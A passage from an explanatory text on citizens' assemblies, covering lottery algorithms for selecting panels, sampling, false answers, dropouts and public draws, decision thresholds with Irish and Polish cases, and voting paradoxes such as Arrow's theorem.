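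The most worrying result for column generation came when the researchers removed the quotas for one feature at a time, such as age, and measured how often each method still met them. For many combinations of pool and feature, column generation never did. If the feature was age, for example, no panel in its lottery had every age group within the range the organisers had wanted, even though such panels existed and met all the other quotas. MAXENTROPY always gives such panels some chance, though in several cases it was too small for any to appear in the researchers' samples.

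Missing one range by a single seat was enough to fail the test, so the result does not mean that column generation shut out whole age groups. But if organisers forget to set a quota for, say, housing, the software may have ruled out every panel with the right mix of renters and owners before the draw begins. MAXENTROPY leaves the mix to chance, though it cannot correct a skewed pool.

### Equal chances or maximum randomness

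Political theorists usually defend equal chances as a matter of justice. Flanigan and colleagues cite Fredrik Engelstad, who considered equality the strongest argument for choosing people by lot, and Peter Stone, who argues that people with equal claims to an office should have equal chances of getting it. Equal chances also matter for a practical reason, because if a program hardly ever picks people with certain combinations of features, assemblies will hardly ever hear from them.

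The argument for maximum randomness is that every valid panel, rather than every volunteer, should have an equal chance. If the quotas state everything the organisers require, they have no reason to prefer one valid panel to another, and an equal draw avoids preferring one by accident. MAXENTROPY also leaves the organisers fewer choices to justify, because only one lottery has the highest entropy. Making volunteers' chances "as equal as possible" can mean seeking the highest minimum chance, the lowest Gini coefficient or the best GOLDILOCKS score, and each may lead to a different lottery. The MAXENTROPY lottery is also the hardest to predict, so there is less point in bribing or threatening volunteers before the draw.

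That uniqueness does not show that the rule is the right one, and the answer still depends on quotas that someone chose. In the eight-person pool, MAXENTROPY gives two people a third of the chance that the other six have, although the quotas allow everyone an equal chance. The young woman's chance is lower only because she fits on fewer panels, which has no bearing on her claim to a seat. LEXIMIN gives people unequal chances only when the quotas make equal chances impossible.

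Giving every volunteer an equal chance does not give everyone invited an equal chance, as the example of the 200 invitations showed. Flanigan, Gölz and two co-authors earlier proposed a method that aims for equal chances across the whole population by favouring the kinds of volunteers least likely to accept an invitation. Organisers can calculate chances within the pool, but this method would also require them to estimate how likely each person was to volunteer. Flanigan and colleagues now warn that such estimates could be biased and hard to explain.

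Fairness to individuals and variety in the lottery conflict much less than this debate suggests. Fixing everyone's chances still leaves a huge number of possible lotteries, and organisers can choose the most random of them. FAIRMAXENTROPY scored 0.910 for diversity using LEXIMIN's chances, while MAXENTROPY scored 0.914 without them, so fairness barely reduced variety. It seems best to set individual chances first, with LEXIMIN or GOLDILOCKS, and then make the lottery as random as those chances allow.

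The obstacle to using FAIRMAXENTROPY is computing time. With LEXIMIN's chances as its target, it handled only 48 of the 86 pools within its half-hour limit, and in some of those it moved towards the target without reaching it. Column generation found LEXIMIN's lottery for 84 of the pools within 15 minutes. FAIRMAXENTROPY tends to fail on pools with many quotas, where organisers care most about who is on the panel. *Maximally Random Sortition* describes a plan to add MAXENTROPY to the Panelot website, where organisers can already run LEXIMIN, but says only that FAIRMAXENTROPY might be added later.

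## False answers, dropouts and public proof of a fair draw

LEXIMIN, MAXENTROPY and the other selection programs start from a finished list of volunteers. To get that list, organisers have to invite people at random, but some countries have no national register to draw names from. Some volunteers may then give false answers, and some of the people selected will drop out. The public also cannot tell whether the draw was fair unless the organisers find a way to show it.

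### Sampling towns before people

The Nordic countries keep central population registers, so organisers there can draw names directly. British and American organisers write to random addresses on postal lists. In Germany and Italy, each municipality keeps its own register, and organisers have to ask each one for names. They therefore draw a limited number of towns first, then residents within those towns.

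Gölz, Maly and colleagues (2025) took up this problem in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* after talking to German organisers. For an assembly like the German parliament's on nutrition, the organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters to at most 80 municipalities and give every resident an equal chance of getting one. Germany has 84 million residents, so that chance is about one in 4,200. Each municipality can also take only a limited number of letters, because the smallest has nine inhabitants and many municipalities are reluctant to hand over the names of more than about 10 per cent of their residents.

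Survey researchers usually draw towns with chances in proportion to their population, then take the same number of people from each. A large town is more likely to be drawn, but each of its residents is then less likely to be picked, so everyone has the same overall chance. Here, each of the 80 towns would get 250 letters, which is impossible in a village of nine people. A survey can compensate by giving a villager's answers extra weight, but an assembly can't give one person several seats. German organisers had therefore relaxed their targets for the number of letters and towns.

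Gölz and colleagues developed several methods that meet all the conditions. The easiest to explain, BUCKETS, sorts municipalities by size into groups and draws one from each group, with chances in proportion to population. The town drawn gets all of its group's letters. Suppose a group has 60 letters and three towns, with 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 residents. Their chances of being drawn are one in six, one in three and one in two. A resident of the smallest town then has a 1/6 × 60/10,000, or one in 1,000, chance of getting a letter, and the same calculation gives the same result for the other two towns. Each town also knows in advance how many letters it would get if drawn.

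After the nutrition assembly had taken place, the researchers tested their methods on its data. The organisers had divided the country into 42 groups by state and town size, and every method found a workable plan for each group. BUCKETS had trouble in five groups because a very small village limited how many letters the other places in its bucket could get. A method based on column generation avoided this problem. It aimed to give a town four times as large as another twice as many letters and twice the chance of being drawn. It came very close to its targets in 35 groups, but its plans are harder to explain to the public.

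Equal chances do not guarantee a good geographical spread. With only 80 municipalities for 42 groups, many groups of medium and large towns got just one. All the letters for a state's medium-sized towns might then go to one town, whose residents could have unusual views on the question.

### Claiming a scarce feature

Volunteers describe themselves on a form, and organisers cannot easily check many of the answers. A volunteer who lies might raise their own chance of selection, lower someone else's or win extra seats for a group. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) showed that LEXIMIN is highly vulnerable to such lies.

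An example adapted from Baharav and Flanigan shows why. A panel of 20 needs ten urban and ten rural members, and ten graduates and ten non-graduates. The pool of 400 has 199 urban graduates, 100 urban non-graduates, 100 rural graduates and one rural non-graduate. The panel can meet these quotas only if it has as many rural non-graduates as urban graduates, so it can include at most one urban graduate. LEXIMIN always selects the rural non-graduate because that maximises each urban graduate's chance of selection, which is still only 0.5 per cent.

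Suppose one of the rural graduates leaves the degree off the form. The pool then appears to have two rural non-graduates, and LEXIMIN seats both every time. The lie raises that person's chance of a seat from 9 to 100 per cent.

| Method | Rural graduate's chance if honest | Same person's chance after lying | Each urban graduate's chance if all are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 9.0% | 100% | 0.50% |
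| MAXENTROPY | 9.3% | 58% | 0.35% |
| GOLDILOCKS | 9.3% | 50% | 0.35% |
| Minimising the highest chance | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.05% |

Nobody can gain more from lying than the highest chance of selection the program gives anyone, so keeping that chance low limits the gain. In this pool, a program that only minimises the highest chance removes the incentive to lie completely, but it gives the 199 urban graduates almost no chance of selection. GOLDILOCKS is a compromise that halves the liar's chance compared with LEXIMIN and gives urban graduates about 70 per cent of the chance they would have under LEXIMIN.

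Inviting more people can also help. Baharav and Flanigan prove that if a fixed share of the pool is willing to lie, the limit on what any of them can gain under GOLDILOCKS roughly halves each time the pool quadruples, while under LEXIMIN the possible gain may not shrink at all. *Maximally Random Sortition* proves that MAXENTROPY resists lying as well as any method can, though under different assumptions. The proof for GOLDILOCKS requires every combination of features in the pool to have more volunteers than the panel has seats, and real pools with six or seven quotas will rarely come close to that.

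Baharav and Flanigan also looked at nine real pools. In the worst one, LEXIMIN's highest chance of selection was 3.5 times the lowest possible maximum, while GOLDILOCKS's was 1.4 times. In four of the pools, LEXIMIN's highest chance was already as low as possible, so organisers could have reduced the incentive to give false answers only by loosening the quotas or recruiting more of the scarce volunteers.

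The proofs assume that liars know the program and everyone in the pool. Real volunteers don't know this, but they could easily guess that people without degrees are scarce. Nobody seems to have good figures on how often people lie, and the inconsistent answers about climate concern at Climate Assembly UK may not have been lies. Organisers can ask for proof of age or address, but a concealed degree is much harder to detect.

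### Choosing alternates before anyone leaves

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some panel members drop out or fail to turn up, as happened at Belgium's G1000. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined records from 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Dropout rates were higher among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education. Some of these groups are also less likely to volunteer, so dropouts can bring back the underrepresentation that the quotas were meant to correct.

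By the first day it is too late to recruit replacements, so organisers line up alternates in advance. Some select a complete second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Assos and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer people:

1. A program uses records of past assemblies to estimate how each feature affects a person's chance of dropping out, and multiplies the effects together. If an older homeowner has a 5 per cent chance, and being young doubles it and renting raises it by half, a young renter has a 15 per cent chance.
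2. It simulates the dropouts 300 times, using each panel member's estimated chance.
3. It searches the remaining volunteers for the set of alternates that would, on average, bring the panel closest to its quotas once the best replacements had stepped in.

The alternates need not individually match each person who leaves. If a young man and an older woman drop out, a young woman and an older man can replace them without changing the balance of age or sex.

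The researchers first tested the method on the people who had actually dropped out of three American assemblies. It did best in one, but in the other two a simpler version that assumed everyone was equally likely to leave did better, although one of those assemblies had lost only one person. The estimates for each assembly were bound to be rough because they came from just two others. Both versions usually beat a scaled-down second panel.

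The method did much better when the researchers simulated dropouts from its own estimates. With half as many alternates as panel members, it met the quotas as well as organisers could have by choosing from the whole pool after seeing who had left. But this test assumes the estimates are correct. A further test with six alternates added random errors to the estimates. In two of the assemblies, ignoring the estimates worked better only when the errors could reach 40 percentage points or more. The simpler version still seems safer for organisers with poor records.

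### Panels built to withstand dropouts

Organisers can also seat a few extra people from the start, so that the panel is still about the right size and mix after some have left. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) designed a program that does this and allows for errors in the estimates of each person's chance of dropping out. The organisers decide how wrong each estimate might be, say by 15 percentage points, and set a lowest and a highest chance of selection for everyone in the pool.

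The program then works like a game between two players. One sets the volunteers' chances of selection, and the other picks the most damaging dropouts that the margin of error allows. After many rounds (1,000 in the tests), the program averages each volunteer's chances across the rounds and uses those averages to draw a panel at random. In principle the method can handle people dropping out together, for instance because of bad weather, but the researchers found that calculation impractical, so their tests treated each dropout as independent.

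They used data from six Australian assemblies to compare the program with a version of the method from Assos and colleagues that picks a whole panel. With no limits on anyone's chance of selection, the new program came closer to the intended size in five of the six. For a target of 50 members, it left about 49 on average after dropouts, while the older method left about 55. In one assembly both left far too many, about 63 and 68 members for a target of 49.

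The new program did less well on quotas. The selection chances it calculated usually matched or beat the older method's, but the panels actually drawn from those chances missed the quotas by more, especially when the quotas were small or tight. Gambhir and colleagues also found that overestimating errors tended to do more harm than underestimating them.

When the researchers removed the limits that kept everyone's selection chances nearly equal, the worst expected miss shrank by 30 to 80 per cent of the quota's upper limit. For a group with an upper limit of ten seats, that is three to eight people. The older method sets no such limits, and in all six pools it made some volunteers certain of a seat and gave others no chance.

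With alternates, organisers can wait to see who leaves before deciding which ones to use. But Assos and colleagues acknowledge that their program chooses alternates without a lottery. This may favour groups that are less likely to drop out, and it gives people who lie about themselves another way onto the panel.

### Drawing a numbered panel in public

Someone watching a selection program sees only a list of names at the end. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, argue that observers should be able to see each volunteer's chance of selection without knowing much about probability, and to check that the draw really uses those chances. Organisers in Michigan tried a way of doing this in 2020:

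1. A program calculates a fair lottery over panels, for example with LEXIMIN.
2. It converts the lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999. More likely panels appear on the list several times.
3. The organisers publish the list, with a code in place of each volunteer's name.
4. They draw three digits from lottery machines in public, and the panel with that number serves.

Anyone can count how many of the 1,000 panels include a particular volunteer and so work out that person's chance of being chosen. A volunteer on 64 panels has a 6.4 per cent chance.

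The conversion causes small errors because a panel with a probability of 0.24 per cent cannot appear 2.4 times. If the program rounded every panel's count to the nearest whole number, the errors could add up. Someone on 100 such panels would appear on the list 200 times instead of 240, and so have a 20 per cent chance of selection instead of 24 per cent. The program therefore rounds some counts up and others down, so that each volunteer's errors mostly cancel out.

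Flanigan and colleagues prove that with k seats and m numbered panels, the program can always keep the change in anyone's chance of selection to k/m or less. For 40 seats and 1,000 panels, that limit is 4 percentage points, which could be serious for a volunteer whose fair chance is only 3 per cent. But this is a worst case, and in 11 real pools the researchers found lists that left everyone's chances almost unchanged. Organisers who want a stronger guarantee can add a fourth digit to the panel numbers, which allows 10,000 panels and lowers the limit to 0.4 points.

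This approach suits LEXIMIN because column generation produces a manageable set of panels with known probabilities. MAXENTROPY gives every valid panel a chance, and there are usually far too many to list. The organisers can only publish 1,000 panels that the program draws at random, so how often a volunteer appears depends partly on luck. Someone with a 0.1 per cent chance of selection would be missing from the list about 37 per cent of the time.

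*Maximally Random Sortition* calculates that with 1,000 volunteers and 10,000 panels, there is at least a 99 per cent probability that every published chance is within 2.5 percentage points of the true one. Using ten times as many panels cuts this margin to about a third, but cuts the limit for LEXIMIN to a tenth. MAXENTROPY is just as fair with the extra step, because drawing 1,000 panels at random and then picking one is equivalent to drawing a single panel. But spectators see only the second draw, so if a volunteer is on none of the 1,000 panels, they cannot tell whether this is due to bad luck or tampering.

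With either program, spectators can watch the machines and confirm that the winning panel was on the published list. Volunteers who know their own codes can check their chances of being chosen. If the organisers also publish the features that go with each code, anyone can check that every panel meets the quotas.

Spectators cannot see whether the invitations went to random people, whether every code belongs to a real volunteer or whether the volunteers told the truth. Someone would have to rerun the program on the pool's data to find out whether a fairer list was possible, but releasing those data could identify people with rare combinations of features. The organisers could also generate several lists and publish the one they liked best. With LEXIMIN this would hardly change anyone's chance of being chosen, but it could change which people serve together. A fair draw also does not show that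 the quotas were justified.

Replacements can weaken the proof further. If five of the 40 people drawn in public drop out and are replaced by alternates whom a program chose in private, an eighth of the final panel will not have been drawn in public.

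## Majority, supermajority and consensus

Once members have heard the evidence and drafted proposals, they need a decision rule. Suppose a panel of 40 is considering whether a city should close its centre to cars. Twenty-four support the closure, ten have doubts but could accept it, and six oppose it. Depending on the rule, the panel could recommend the closure, make no recommendation or only report the percentages.

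### Six ways to finish

Under a simple majority, a proposal passes if more than half of those voting support it, so 24 votes are enough for the closure. Neither side starts with an advantage, except that a tie usually leaves things as they are. The rule stops a smaller group from blocking a larger one, without giving the smaller group anything in return. Using it assumes that people who disagree about values can settle the matter by counting votes, and a lukewarm vote has the same weight as a passionate one.

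An 80 per cent supermajority requires 32 votes, so the closure fails if only its 24 supporters vote for it. When members seriously disagree over values, the assembly therefore tends to make no recommendation, which usually means that nothing changes. This protects any group of nine or more members who prefer things as they are, but gives no similar protection to a group that size that wants a change.

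Unanimity has the same default but gives every member a veto, which protects even a lone dissenter. Members must either resolve a disagreement over values or leave the question undecided. Unanimity is also very hard to reach. Even if 99 per cent of the public would accept a proposal, a random panel of 40 would be unanimous only about two times in three.

Consensus usually means that members can live with a proposal, even if it is not their first choice. Thirty-four of the 40 can live with the closure, and a facilitator would ask the other six what would have to change. An exemption for disabled drivers might satisfy some of them. If strong objections remain, the assembly by default either makes no recommendation or takes a vote. This method gives strong objections more weight than mild preferences. It rests on the assumption that members can often agree on a tolerable option even when they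 disagree about the best one.

Members can also write a joint statement. Flanigan and Volić give the example of the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel studies a measure before a public vote and writes a statement explaining the options to voters. Such a statement can set out both sides without choosing between them, so members who disagree about values only have to agree on a fair description of their disagreement. By default, the statement leaves out anything they cannot agree how to word. This protects voters' freedom to decide, although confident writers probably influence the text more than other members.

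In a deliberative poll, the organisers would report that 60 per cent of participants supported the closure, 25 per cent had doubts and 15 per cent opposed it. There is no default because participants make no collective decision. They are under less pressure to agree, and the organisers measure disagreement over values without trying to resolve it. The government still has to decide how much support is enough, and can do so after seeing the figures.

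### Testing the 80 per cent threshold

Several guides for organisers recommend a threshold of around 80 per cent. The OECD reasons that an assembly should produce a collective view, so about four-fifths of members should accept each recommendation. The Australian facilitation company MosaicLab argues that a 51 per cent majority leaves 49 per cent dissatisfied and likely to protest. Spada and Peixoto point out that neither guide mentions the problem of small samples. But some practitioners, including Kyle Redman, now also use the threshold to defend small panels. If 80 per cent of a panel agrees, the panel could overstate public support by almost 30 percentage points and most of the public would still be in favour.

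This argument can be tested with a panel of 40. Assume that each member is an independent random draw from a very large public, that everyone chosen takes part, that each votes yes or no, and that nobody changes their mind. If a share p of the public supports a proposal, the chance of at least 32 yes votes is:

the sum, for k from 32 to 40, of [40! / (k! × (40 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(40 − k)

| Public support | Chance of a simple majority (21 votes) | Chance of 80 per cent (32 votes) |
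|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43.7% | 0.009% |
| 60% | 87.0% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 99.4% | 11.1% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 59.3% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 98.4% |

If the public is evenly split, only about one 40-member panel in 11,000 reaches 32 votes, so the threshold is very good at stopping a panel from endorsing something most people don't want. It also gives some protection against self-selection. In the earlier example, uneven refusals turned an evenly split public into a pool that was two-thirds in favour. A panel drawn from that pool would have a 98 per cent chance of passing the proposal by simple majority, but only a 5 per cent chance of reaching 32 votes.

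The drawback is that the panel also rejects most of the proposals the public wants. A proposal with 70 per cent public support passes only about one time in nine. Reaching 80 per cent on the panel is therefore good evidence that the public supports a proposal, but falling short is very weak evidence that it doesn't.

These figures do not predict how real assemblies vote, because members talk to each other and rewrite proposals before voting. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), mini-publics typically reach high rates of agreement. But if 32 members agree because they discussed the question, their votes are no longer 32 independent pieces of evidence about the public.

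Spada and Peixoto's most serious objection concerns arguments that the panel never hears. Suppose a panel has to choose between options A and B, and the recruitment missed a group whose arguments would have persuaded everyone to choose B. Without that group, the panel overwhelmingly supports A and easily passes the 80 per cent mark. The threshold can make up for some unlucky draws, but not for the absence of those arguments.

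They also worry that a high threshold encourages shallow agreement and discourages minorities and people who doubt their own influence from taking part. The evidence on participation is thin, since it comes mostly from research on turnout under different electoral systems.

### How a threshold favours the status quo

If 28 of the 40 members want to change a law and 12 want to keep it, an 80 per cent rule gives the 12 what they want. Rewording the question as a proposal to keep the law does not change this, because the proposal would fail with 12 votes but the law would stay in force anyway.

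Spada and Peixoto argue that supermajority thresholds push assemblies towards their least controversial ideas, even when most of the public would prefer something more radical. Constitutions are hard to amend for the same reason. They concede that no case studies show a threshold making an assembly's demands less radical, and they think other causes, such as cheap standardised assemblies, also contribute.

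One reply is that existing law deserves some advantage, because people have made plans around it and some changes are hard to undo. An unelected body should perhaps also need broad agreement before it claims to speak for the public. If an assembly is only advisory, parliament can still make the change without its recommendation.

These are good reasons for caution before a country permits something irreversible, but the effects of delay can be irreversible too, as with climate change. People who suffer under the existing law also gain nothing from its stability. The French convention's 75.6 per cent majority on assisted dying would have fallen short of an 80 per cent threshold, so the convention might have made no recommendation on the main question.

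A threshold is easier to defend if it only decides which proposals count as broadly agreed, or which ones a government must carry out. If the organisers also publish every vote, a proposal that falls short can still influence the debate.

### Ireland's ballots on abortion

Ireland's 2016–18 assembly used simple majorities. In April 2017, after four weekends of evidence and discussion, its members voted on Article 40.3.3 of the constitution. The Eighth Amendment had added this article in 1983 to protect the right to life of the unborn, with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother.

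Members had suggested issues for the ballot, and the chair, Mary Laffoy, drafted it with her staff and a group of legal experts. In the draft, each result determined the next question. Under the Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot 1*, voting would end if a majority voted to retain the article in full. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) published the results.

| Ballot | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retain Article 40.3.3 in full, or not | Retain 12, not retain 79 |
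| 2 | Delete the article, or replace or amend it | Delete 39, replace or amend 50 |
| 3 | Authorise parliament to make the law, or address abortion in the constitution itself | Parliament 51, constitution 38 |
| 4B | The reasons for which abortion should be lawful, and any time limits | 64% for abortion without restriction as to reasons |

Members voted in booths while facilitators and note-takers were out of the room, and a retired election official oversaw the count. According to a transcript from the Citizens' Assembly (2017), the chair had a casting vote in a tie. From the second ballot on, members could tick "prefer not to state an opinion", so that those who had opposed any change did not have to choose between kinds of change. The organisers left these answers out when they calculated majorities. Two members ticked the box in the second ballot, so the 50 votes for replacing or amending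 the article were 56 per cent of the 89 remaining votes.

That second vote does not measure opinion on abortion, because a member who wanted a liberal law could have voted to replace the article for the sake of legal certainty. The legal experts had warned that nobody could be sure what would follow if the article were removed without a replacement. Parliament might be free to legislate, but the courts might also revive older implied rights of the unborn or give priority to the woman's rights.

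The 12 members who had voted to keep the article may also have decided the second ballot. The vote was secret, so we cannot tell, but if all 12 chose "replace or amend", the members who wanted change preferred deletion by 39 to 38.

Members had some control over the ballots' wording. The draft of the third ballot mentioned the rights of the unborn, and members added the rights of the pregnant woman. The draft of the last ballot listed eight reasons for abortion, including "on request", and the final version had 13. Support ranged from 99 per cent when there was a real physical risk to the woman's life to 64 per cent with no restriction as to reasons. It was 89 per cent after rape and 72 per cent for socio-economic reasons.

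The 64 per cent combines three answers to the question of when abortion without restriction as to reasons should be lawful. Of those who stated an opinion, about 31 per cent would have allowed it up to 12 weeks, 28 per cent up to 22 weeks, and 5 per cent with no time limit. About 36 per cent said it should never be lawful. "Never" would have won if the organisers had picked the single answer with the most votes, but they had announced beforehand that they would add the other three together. This was reasonable, because someone who would allow abortion up to 22 weeks presumably prefers a 12-week limit to a ban. On that assumption, a 12-week limit had the support of 64 per cent and a 22-week limit only 33 per cent.

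An 80 per cent threshold would have changed the result greatly. The assembly would still have rejected keeping the article as it was, since 87 per cent voted against doing so, but no option in the second or third ballot came close to 80 per cent. The assembly could have recommended legal abortion after rape or for serious risks to health, but not abortion without restriction. The amendment that voters approved in 2018 let parliament regulate abortion, much as the assembly had recommended in the third ballot.

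The assembly settled its wider recommendations without a vote. Members wrote suggestions on a form, and the chair chose five themes for the final report, including better sex education and equal access to obstetric care. This method left more to the chair's judgement than the secret ballots did, but the matters were less divisive.

### Polish assemblies and the mayor's promise

The Irish parliament had not promised to do what its assembly recommended. Mayor Paweł Adamowicz of Gdańsk, in northern Poland, made a stronger promise but set a higher threshold. After heavy rain flooded parts of the city in 2016, he agreed to hold a citizens' assembly and to treat any recommendation with at least 80 per cent support as binding. Marcin Gerwin, who had proposed the assembly, describes how the voting works in *Designing the Process of Delivering Recommendations by the Citizens' Assembly*.

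For a single proposal, members choose among eight answers. Three of them count as support: "I strongly agree", "I agree", and agreement with doubts or reservations. Gdańsk's third assembly had 56 members, so a proposal needed 45 votes to reach 80 per cent, and 12 members could block it. Those 45 votes could come from 15 members who strongly agree, 15 who agree and 15 who have reservations. The rule therefore measures whether 80 per cent of members can live with a proposal more than whether they really want it. The closure of the city centre would pass under the same rule, with 34 votes out of 40.

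If proposals conflict, members rank them, and the organisers score the rankings using a points system called the Modified Borda Count. With three options, a member who ranks them all gives three points to the first, two to the second and one to the third. Gerwin explains that the organisers divide each option's points by the highest possible total to see whether it has enough support.

Suppose 30 of the 56 members rank an option first, 20 rank it second and six rank it last. It gets 90 + 40 + 6 = 136 of a possible 168 points, or 81 per cent, although only 54 per cent of members put it first. An 81 per cent score is therefore not equivalent to 81 per cent of members voting yes.

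Other Polish cities adopted similar rules. *Institutionalizing Democratic Innovations in Poland* (Pospieszna and Hoffmann, 2026) examined the rules of ten local assemblies and found that a binding threshold had become standard. In 2023, 43 recommendations passed the 80 per cent threshold in Kraków's assembly on transport, and 51 did in Rzeszów's on climate. So an assembly can still produce recommendations under a high threshold, at least on questions where members can adjust the details.

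*Comparison of the Rules of Procedure (RoP) in local Polish Citizens' Assemblies* shows that seven of the ten cities provided for trial votes before the final one. In Poznań, whether a recommendation was binding also depended on how strongly members supported it, and members could appeal the result if they suspected a breach of the rules.

According to newDemocracy's *Embedding Deliberative Democracy in Poland*, the mayor of Gdańsk must consider holding an assembly if 1,000 people sign a request, and must hold one if 5,000 sign. A mayor's promise to treat an assembly's proposals as binding is political, since Polish law does not give assemblies power to make decisions. Requiring 80 per cent support for a proposal probably makes that promise easier to give, because proposals with such broad support are less likely to cause a dispute.

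*Understanding the policy impact of Citizens' Assemblies* examined whether the promise in Gdańsk was kept. The city had carried out around 75 per cent of the recommendations from 2016–17. Almost a quarter were too general for the researcher to judge. At least 11 per cent became policy for other reasons, such as national law, and the city had planned or started some measures before the assemblies met. Some interviewees thought officials had used the assemblies to legitimise decisions they had already made.

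A high threshold may have contributed to this, because few people are likely to oppose vague proposals or things the city already does. But the study did not test that explanation, and the assemblies also backed a ban on burning coal in home furnaces within five years, which was neither vague nor trivial.

### Why newDemocracy delays voting

The newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organisation that runs citizens' juries, also uses an 80 per cent rule, but only as a last resort. Carson and Schecter (2019) argue in *The Role of Voting in Citizens' Juries* that an early vote makes people pick a side, which makes it harder for them to accept criticism or take in new information. They also argue that a group tends to stop looking for something better once one side has a majority.

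They would have the facilitator ask what members disagree about, which answers they propose and why each group supports its own. The members then look for a new answer, or sometimes a new question, that everyone could accept. If someone opposes a draft, the facilitator asks what would have to change for that person to support it. A facilitator can also ask members to stand along a line according to how much they agree. This shows where the difficulties are but does not decide the question.

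If the group is still stuck, newDemocracy tests for 80 per cent support, a rule it discusses beforehand with the members and whoever commissioned the jury. Carson and Schecter are more willing to use votes in groups of more than 50, preferably after small groups have looked for agreement. They favour secret ballots because these reduce pressure to conform. In the Irish Constitutional Convention, secrecy also let politicians vote without fear of their parties or the media.

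The newDemocracy Foundation reports that a group that seems evenly divided can often reach 90 to 100 per cent agreement when members who object to a proposal are asked what would need to change. This is based on the foundation's own experience, and it acknowledges that there is little research on when mini-publics should vote. The method seems best suited to questions with many adjustable parts, such as a city's transport plan. It is less promising when members disagree about whether something is permissible at all. For example, a member who thinks abortion is wrong in every case may have no change to suggest.

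Long discussion can also tire members, who may then agree partly because they want to finish. The trial votes in Poland are a useful compromise because they show which proposals need work while members can still change them. A secret trial vote should also leave members feeling less committed to their positions than a show of hands would.

### Minority reports

Carson and Schecter strongly encourage minority reports when members cannot agree. In a minority report, dissenting members explain their views alongside the assembly's recommendations. On a question of value, the public can learn more from these explanations than from a percentage. An opponent of assisted dying who reads that 23 per cent of a panel voted no learns that other people share that view, but not whether they had good reasons or whether the majority answered those reasons.

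The OECD describes a slightly different kind of minority report, which lists proposals that had some support but not enough to pass. Under an 80 per cent rule, this "minority" report could include a proposal backed by 31 of 40 members, more than three-quarters of the panel. Organisers should therefore print the number of supporters next to each proposal.

Minority reports may make members less willing to compromise, because they know they can publish their own version. Offering them only after the group has tried to agree reduces this risk. Organisers also have to decide how many members it takes to write one. In Gdańsk, a draft recommendation needs at least five supporters before the organisers publish it for comment. The same number would work for a minority report on a panel of about 50. It would keep one person's eccentric view from appearing as prominently as a recommendation, while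 letting a group far too small to block anything explain why it disagreed.

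## Why the same opinions can yield different decisions

Ireland's assembly backed abortion without restriction as to reasons, although more members chose "never" than any other option on the ballot. When a ballot has more than two options, organisers must choose a counting method as well as a threshold, and the result can depend on the method.

### Eleven ballots and three winners

Flanigan and Volić give an example in which eleven voters rank four options.

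| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | B | D | A | C |
| 4 | C | A | B | D |
| 1 | A | C | B | D |
| 1 | A | C | D | B |

Three common methods pick three different winners:

- **Pairwise comparison.** The winner is the option that beats each of the others one against one. A beats B by 6 to 5, C by 7 to 4 and D by 6 to 5, so A wins.
- **Borda points.** Each ballot gives three points to its first choice, two to its second, one to its third and none to its last. B wins with 20 points, ahead of A with 19, C with 16 and D with 11.
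- **Instant runoff.** The option with the fewest first places drops out, and its ballots pass to their next choice, until one option has a majority. D drops out with no first places, then A with two. Both of A's ballots go to C, which beats B by 6 to 5.

B's victory on points depends on D, an option that nobody ranks first and that loses to each of the others head-to-head. B's five supporters rank D second, which pushes A down to third on their ballots. If the organisers remove D and recount with two points for a first place and one for a second, A wins with 13 points, and B and C get 10 each. So whoever decides whether D is on the ballot also decides whether A or B wins. B's supporters could also have ranked D second deliberately, to push A down. Polish assemblies that score rankings with the Modified Borda Count run the same risks.

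Such conflicts seem to be rare in public elections. Flanigan and Volić report that instant runoff and pairwise comparison chose the same winner more than 99 per cent of the time in a database of about 3,000 ranked elections from the United States, Scotland and Australia. This finding is less reassuring for a panel of 40, where one or two ballots can change the order in which options drop out.

### Arrow's theorem

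In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings is free of such faults. His theorem covers any method that turns individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and the group's ranking is always consistent. If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.
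- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put any other option.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows.

Borda points break the third condition, as the example with D shows. Instant runoff breaks it too, since C wins the full ballot but would lose to A by 7 to 4 if they were the only options.

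Pairwise comparison meets the third condition but fails the first, because majority preferences can form a cycle like the one in the moral parliament, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If an assembly with these preferences votes in stages, the option introduced last wins. If the chair starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C, but if the chair starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A.

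Arrow's theorem shows that every method goes wrong for some set of rankings, but not that this happens often. Organisers can still announce their method before the ballot, as the Irish organisers did, so that nobody can choose it to suit the result.

### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

Yes-or-no votes have a similar problem when the questions are connected. Suppose an assembly of 90 is considering whether to legalise assisted dying. All members agree that the law should change only if adults have a right to choose how they die and safeguards can protect vulnerable people from pressure.

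| Members | Is there a right to choose? | Do safeguards work? | Legalise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | Yes | No | No |
| 30 | No | Yes | No |
| **Whole assembly** | **Yes, 60 to 30** | **Yes, 60 to 30** | **No, 60 to 30** |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the assembly as a whole accepts both reasons for legalisation and rejects legalisation itself. The assembly recommends legalisation if the organisers hold votes on the two reasons and draw the conclusion from them, but recommends against it if they ask only about legalisation.

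Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma and show that it can arise in any group that decides connected questions. In one example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a device that guards against electrocution. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable, and each rejects a different one of these conditions. Each condition therefore has a two-to-one majority, although all three employees oppose the sacrifice.

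List and Pettit prove that majority voting is not the only method with this flaw. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it meets three conditions:

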